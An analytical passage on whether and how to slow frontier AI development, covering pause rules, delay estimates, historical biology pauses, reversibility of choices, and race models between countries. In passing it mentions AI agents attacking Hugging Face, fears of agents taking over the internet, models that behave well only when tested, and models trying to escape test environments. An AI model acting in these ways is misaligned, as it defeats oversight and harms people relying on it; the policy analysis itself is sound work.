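- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research;
- a time lag, so that companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier; and
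- a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The pause would be the easiest to enforce but would leave no computing power for safety research, while the minimum shares would guarantee some. Lifland and colleagues want companies to publish this research because regulators can hardly tell safety work from work that makes AI more capable, and a company has little reason to do capability work if its rivals can read the results. A limit on risk would reward anything that made AI safer, but it depends on assessors being able to measure the danger. In August the group thought this limit was probably the ideal rule, but by December Lifland was linking to a post from the group that argued against using it for now.

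In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down immediately. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he wants democratic countries to coordinate limits on AI progress and seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He still thinks 2023 would have been too early to slow down, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

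Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research a "speed limit". Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, it would start at a fixed length, though an agency could extend it as evidence came in. Lifland estimates how much delay such measures would cause:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
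|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with each model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting 14 days, as Anthropic has promised to try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would set dangerous abilities back by only two or three days, according to the same estimates. At the rate Gan assumes, an extra 3.5 to 5 months of ordinary safety research would remove 26 to 35 percent of the later danger. Those months are worth having, but they are much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

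### Problems that only stronger models reveal

A slowdown gives researchers time, but studying today's models may not give them the answers they need. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects the basic disputes about AI to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI for the British government. He puts the chance that AI smarter than humans will kill everyone at roughly 50 percent, which reflects how many of those disputes are still open. He thinks AI development should pause now, without waiting for agreement.

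His premise could also count against a pause. A pause will help if the questions are open because researchers have not had enough time, but if only stronger models can answer them, it will leave researchers with nothing new to study. A ban could still protect people in that case, but only while it lasted.

Some problems probably do need stronger models. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, people in 2029 may think the same of today's models. Bostrom, too, expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system they could launch. Gan calculates how this would affect the best time for a year-long pause in which companies move computing power from development to safety research. If researchers learn at the same rate throughout and everything they learn stays useful, it is best to pause at the start, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent.

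Gan then supposes that the final model makes safety research three times as productive, and that half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies to it. The best time to pause is now just over nine months into the 18, which reduces the risk to 27 percent. Pausing at the start would reduce it to 30 percent, so pausing too early does little harm in this scenario. Pausing very late is much riskier, because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

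*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks a 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. He thinks the driver needs to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing to 50 shortens it by about 70 percent and slowing to 85 by 11 percent. Slowing down is enough if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Stopping is safer, but the driver can't safely continue until the fog lifts or somebody gets out to look for the edge.

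For AI, the equivalent of visibility is how much warning people get before a new ability does serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face was such a warning, since it exposed a dangerous fault while the damage was still small. But one case does not show that the next fault will be visible as early.

### What two earlier pauses taught

Biologists have paused research to make it safer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Scientists complied, and in February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with safety rules that called for stricter containment in riskier experiments and, in some experiments, the use of weakened bacteria that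 could not survive outside a laboratory.

The pause lasted about seven months and produced very little evidence about how dangerous the experiments were. Most of that evidence came later, from doing the experiments. In 1979 American researchers reported putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were much less infectious than the virus. The US National Institutes of Health, which had turned the Asilomar rules into official guidelines, relaxed them as the evidence improved. The pause was valuable mainly because it gave scientists time to work out how to learn from the experiments without taking large risks.

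People learned less from a longer pause. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious, often called gain-of-function research. The government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. In a report of about a thousand pages, Gryphon found that some experiments were riskier than others, but it could not reliably estimate how likely any of them was to start an outbreak, because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

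Funding resumed in December 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest proposals. The pause had not shown how often accidents happen, since it did not require laboratories to count them. People continued to argue about whether to allow such research, and in May 2025 the US government ordered another halt to funding.

Two cases are not many, but they suggest that a pause is more useful when people decide beforehand what they need to find out or design. A pause in which AI companies only served customers could end like the gain-of-function pause, with the main question still unanswered. Asilomar's success will also be hard to repeat, because biologists could work with bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory and AI developers have no containment that reliable.

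### Measuring what a slowdown would achieve

The productivity of safety research would be the most useful thing to measure. Researchers could choose a dangerous behaviour, such as trying to break out of a test environment, and count how often a model does it. A safety team would then work on the model for a few months, and other researchers would count again, using tests the team had not seen.

monthly rate = ln(failures before / failures after) / months

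Suppose a model fails 80 out of 1,000 tests, and 62 out of 1,000 after three months of work. The rate is 0.085, almost exactly the 0.086 that Gan assumes. But chance alone could easily produce a drop from 80 to 62. The 95 percent range for the rate runs from slightly below zero to about 0.19, so the research may have done nothing. With ten times as many tests and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 0.05 and 0.12. Even the larger study would leave some doubt about Gan's plan, which needs a rate of about 0.06.

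A model that detects it is being tested may behave well during the test and badly elsewhere, and nobody knows how closely small failures in a laboratory are related to the risk of catastrophe. Researchers would need to compare test results with incidents in real use, and companies would have to report those incidents.

They could also find out how long safety research stays useful by applying a method developed on last year's model, unchanged, to this year's. If the method halves failures twice in the old model, to a quarter, but only once in the new one, half of the protection has carried over. To see whether stronger models speed up the research, they could give similar teams the same problem and have some use an older model and others a newer one.

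Researchers could estimate how much warning people usually get by testing old models for each serious problem discovered so far and finding the weakest model that shows any sign of it. If careful testing would usually have revealed the problem a year before it did any damage, a moderate slowdown might give companies enough time to react. If problems tend to appear first in the model that does the damage, the case is much stronger for stopping before the next model, or for making each new model only slightly more capable than the last.

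Governments could start collecting such evidence before deciding on a large slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want them to try requiring companies to use between 5 and 20 percent of their computing power for safety research. In Gan's model, raising the share from 5 to 20 percent makes the research only one and a half times as fast. If different companies used different shares during the trial, researchers could check whether that is true.

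## Which choices can be undone when rivals keep going

Whether people can still act on new evidence about AI safety depends on how hard it is to undo what companies and governments have already done, and on what their rivals do in the meantime.

### Degrees of reversibility

Undoing a choice can mean stopping an activity or putting things back as they were. Stopping is usually much easier. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes, but it can't reverse a cyberattack that somebody has already carried out with the model's help. The table lists some choices about AI, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

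| Choice | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model through the company's own servers | Switch it off | Whatever people have already done with it |
| Passing a law with an end date | Let it lapse | Officials and companies that depend on it |
| Building a data centre | Switch it off or use it for something else | The money spent, and chips that somebody could switch on again |
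| Signing a treaty | Give notice and leave | Distrust that makes the next treaty harder |
| Halting research | Lift the ban | Lost time, staff and investment |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody can | Every copy |

Even the easier choices get harder to undo as people come to rely on them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users complained that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. An end date doesn't guarantee that a law will end. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed on schedule in 2004, but Congress renewed Section 702, a surveillance power with an end date, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

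A country can leave a treaty quickly but may find it impossible to replace. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after giving notice, and has never agreed with Russia on new limits on missile defences.

How reversible a choice needs to be depends on the stakes. In the example of the technology with a 0.8 chance of being safe, approving it now is better than waiting a year to find out for certain whether it is safe only if withdrawing it later would recover more than 80 percent of the loss.

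### Publishing a model's weights

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its model LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Some of the benefits of publishing a model come from this same permanence. If a hospital builds its software on an open model, no company can later withdraw the model or raise its price. Publishing can't be undone, but it adds little danger when the model is no more capable than those already available.

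A company with a model that might be dangerous can keep the weights private now and publish them later, but it can't make them private again once they are published. In 2019 OpenAI released smaller versions of its GPT-2 model first, and published the full model nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Such a delay achieves little if another company publishes a comparable model in the meantime. If ten companies could publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent.

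### Could AI development start again after a halt?

Opponents of a long halt often worry that it would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks this risk is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that would do them a lot of good. She compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks that regulating AI too much would do far less damage than regulating it too little. In her view, people who fear a permanent halt must believe they are much better able to decide than later generations will be.

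*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong essay, reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at money. Wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and growing investment. Computing gets cheaper over the long run, but investment depends on momentum and market mood, and investors scare easily. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, and restarting would be difficult. Wolajacy also thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

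In a November 2026 interview with the investment firm a16z, Bostrom raised a more political worry, that temporary restraints could become entrenched. He also raises this danger in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It could happen without anyone intending it. A ban creates officials whose jobs depend on it and protects existing companies from new competitors. A politician who lifts the ban will get the blame for any accident that follows.

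History has examples to suit each of them.

| Activity | Why it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Certain experiments combining DNA | Scientists agreed to pause in 1974 | They resumed after about seven months |
| Much of Britain's AI research | The government cut funding after a critical report in 1973 | A large state programme began in 1983 |
| Nuclear power in Japan | The Fukushima accident in 2011 | 14 of 54 reactors had restarted by the end of 2025 |
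| New nuclear reactors in the United States | Regulators approved none between 1978 and 2012 | The first of the newly approved reactors opened in 2023 |
| Landing people on the Moon | The American programme ended in 1972 | Nobody has done it since |
| Commercial whaling | Countries voted in 1982 for a ban, with a review due by 1990 | The ban is still in force, but Japan left and resumed whaling in 2019 |
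| Cloning people | Many countries banned it after scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 | The bans remain |

Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit as evidence that a halt to AI could last. He thinks it is unclear whether those bans will ever end, unless they become impossible to enforce. But few people want a cloned child or need another Moon landing, while far more want better AI, which supports Grace's argument.

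The American reactors support wolajacy's point about momentum. The first two built after the gap were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost experience. Whaling is the best example of what Bostrom fears, since the ban has outlasted its planned review by more than 35 years. These well-known cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often halts become permanent.

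Lost investment seems more likely to delay AI for a long time than to stop it permanently. Suppose spending on AI fell to a tenth of its present level and the price of computing halved every two years. After about 6.6 years, the smaller budget would buy as much computing as today's budget does. If spending fell to a hundredth, this would take about 13 years. The delay might be longer if computing got cheaper more slowly without the AI industry's orders, but British AI research did come back after a decade.

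Investment need not collapse, either. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety work and products, and start training again if other companies do not follow. The company would keep its income and most of its expertise. Semafor argues that today's AI could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped now, which would give investors a reason to keep building data centres. Irving admits that a conditional pause can be harder to arrange than it sounds, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing.

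How low the risk of a permanent halt must be depends on what the halt is compared with. In the invented scores for the government's decision, a halt was worth 40 if AI was safe anyway or the danger was fixable. Suppose that in those two futures a halt that ends once AI is safe to build is worth 85, and one that never ends is still worth 40. By the worried adviser's probabilities, a halt is then better than full speed if its chance of never ending is below about 49 percent, but better than pacing only if that chance is below about 8 percent. Grace's "low" risk could easily fall between those two figures, which would make a halt better than full speed but worse than pacing.

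### Should people have delayed the industrial revolution?

Barnett also objects to the argument from option value itself. He says that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are generally harder to reverse than small ones. The argument for delaying AI therefore seems to apply to any large change, including the industrial revolution, which made most people much richer and healthier.

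One reply is that the industrial revolution's success does not show that caution would have been wrong at the time. That is fair, but it doesn't show whether a delay would have helped. A stronger reply is that people in 1780 would have learned very little by waiting, because they could not have studied global warming before factories had burned coal for generations. People could also correct many of the harms as they went, by limiting working hours or cleaning up the air, and no single factory could have killed everyone.

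Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify delaying AI. There must also be a real chance that people will learn something during the delay, and a possible disaster that would leave no time for correction. AI probably offers a better chance to learn than steam engines did, because researchers can study today's models, though how much better is disputed.

### How a rival can take away the option to wait

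Arrow and Fisher's planner could wait for more information because nobody else could build on her land, but a country in a race can't stop its rivals from going ahead. In the technology example, waiting a year to learn for certain whether the technology was safe was worth 72. Suppose there is a chance c that a rival goes ahead during that year. If the technology is safe, the rival takes all the gains, and if it is unsafe, the waiting country still suffers the loss of 200.

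value of waiting = 72(1 − c) − 40c = 72 − 112c

Proceeding is worth 40, and waiting is better only if c is below about 29 percent. If an accident would harm only the country that caused it, the limit would be 44 percent. A rival makes waiting less attractive in both cases, but more so when everyone shares the harm.

Theft can also remove the option to slow down. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Christiano argues that if China stole a system while AI was rapidly improving itself, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

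Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds the problem into a real-options model of a race for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Two countries race to deploy it. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deployment, π the chance that the AI is safe, and D the damage to each country if it isn't. If the winner takes everything,

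going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second = −(1 − π)D

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 200. Going first is worth −60 and going second is worth −100, so each country would rather go first, even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 2,000, the values become −960 and −1,000. Going first is still better by 40, because the damage is the same for both countries and cancels out.

Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". With a D of 200, a country wants to beat its rival whenever V is above 20, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V is above 220. Between those values, the country races towards a result that it expects to be bad. Raising D to 2,000 moves the upper limit to 2,020, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

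The trap is even stronger if each country thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a country puts its own chance of building safe AI at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. Its advantage from going first rises from 40 to 60 when the harm from a disaster, D, is 200, and to 240 when D is 2,000. The people who most fear a disaster then have the most reason to race. Tan also expects a smaller disaster to do little to slow the race, because winning would still be worth as much.

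These results hold only if the winner takes nearly everything, a disaster hurts both sides about equally, and holding back does nothing to stop the rival. Tan contrasts this situation with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to hold back.

This result depends mostly on the condition about the rival. If both countries held back for good, each would get 0, which is much better than −60. Suppose there is a chance w that the rival holds back if this country does. Holding back is then worth −100(1 − w), which is better than going first if w is above 40 percent. When D is 2,000, w needs to be only 4 percent, so the size of the disaster matters a great deal once there is some chance of mutual restraint. Similarly, in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation can be stable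 when the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan answers that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his describes a race in which each side already expects the other to speed up.

Tan suggests changing the payoffs. If the loser were guaranteed about 48 percent of the prize in the first example, neither country would deploy until doing so was worthwhile for the two combined. A regulator could achieve the same by requiring a deposit that developers would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. But for a global catastrophe, the full deposit would be twice the damage, which is more than anyone could pay, so Tan thinks deposits would work best against smaller disasters.

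Inspections could also make waiting safe while both countries are far from the goal. Near the end, they might make waiting dangerous, because a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a shared prize.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The United States could slow down alone only while it leads China, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead will last. In July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two countries agree to slow down together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

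The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually and in the open, according to Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the plan, wants the companies to publish everything except their model weights so that outsiders can check their work. Secrecy makes each side fear that the other is about to win, so openness could make both more likely to slow down.

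Better algorithms would make the agreement harder to check. Carlsmith cited a rate at which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continued, a system that now needs 100,000 chips would need about three after ten years, and no inspector could find those. If algorithms improved at a quarter of that rate, the system would still need about 7,400 chips, which are much harder to hide. Plan A is meant to slow research on algorithms, and one reader of the announcement estimated that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If so, limits on data centres would also slow that progress.

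Another reader thinks Plan A should also restrict what researchers may publish. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter rules if they have political support. Secrecy would not solve the problem anyway. If researchers discovered a very efficient method and only the American and Chinese governments knew about it, each could secretly run its own superintelligence. The agreement would then last only if both governments were too frightened to do so, even when they were sure they wouldn't be caught.

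The plan would also let countries keep building data centres. That brings economic benefits, but if the agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately put much more computing power into the race. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years. One contributor to the project would prefer to limit the number of chips and worry less about algorithms, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

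Politics may be a bigger obstacle than inspection. Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" and called some of its methods for preventing cheating "pretty far-out". An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

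### Finding out whether halts end and rivals wait

Historians could help settle the dispute about restarting by listing every halt to a technology that was supposed to be temporary, including the obscure ones, and counting how many ended, but even a good list might not settle it. If 5 of 20 halts had never ended, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate of permanent halts would run from about 9 to 49 percent. In the earlier example, that range would favour pacing over a halt, but at the top of the range a halt would do about as well as full speed. Researchers would also need to check whether halts lasted longer when there was little demand for the technology, since that is Grace's main reason for expecting AI to restart.

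Governments could test inspections before relying on them. American and Chinese teams would take turns, one trying to hide a cluster of chips and the other trying to find it. If inspectors found 70 percent of hidden clusters each year, a secret project would have a 9 percent chance of lasting two years. Whether that was good enough would depend on how long such a project needed to build something dangerous.

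A short pause of the kind Irving describes would provide evidence on both questions. One leading company could stop research on more capable models for three months, say publicly what would make it resume, and record how many staff and investors left and how long it took to regain its old pace. Its rivals' reaction would also be the first direct evidence about w, the chance that others hold back when one company does. Three months would be too short to show what a ten-year halt would do, but if the company could not restart easily even after three months, wolajacy's worry would look much stronger.
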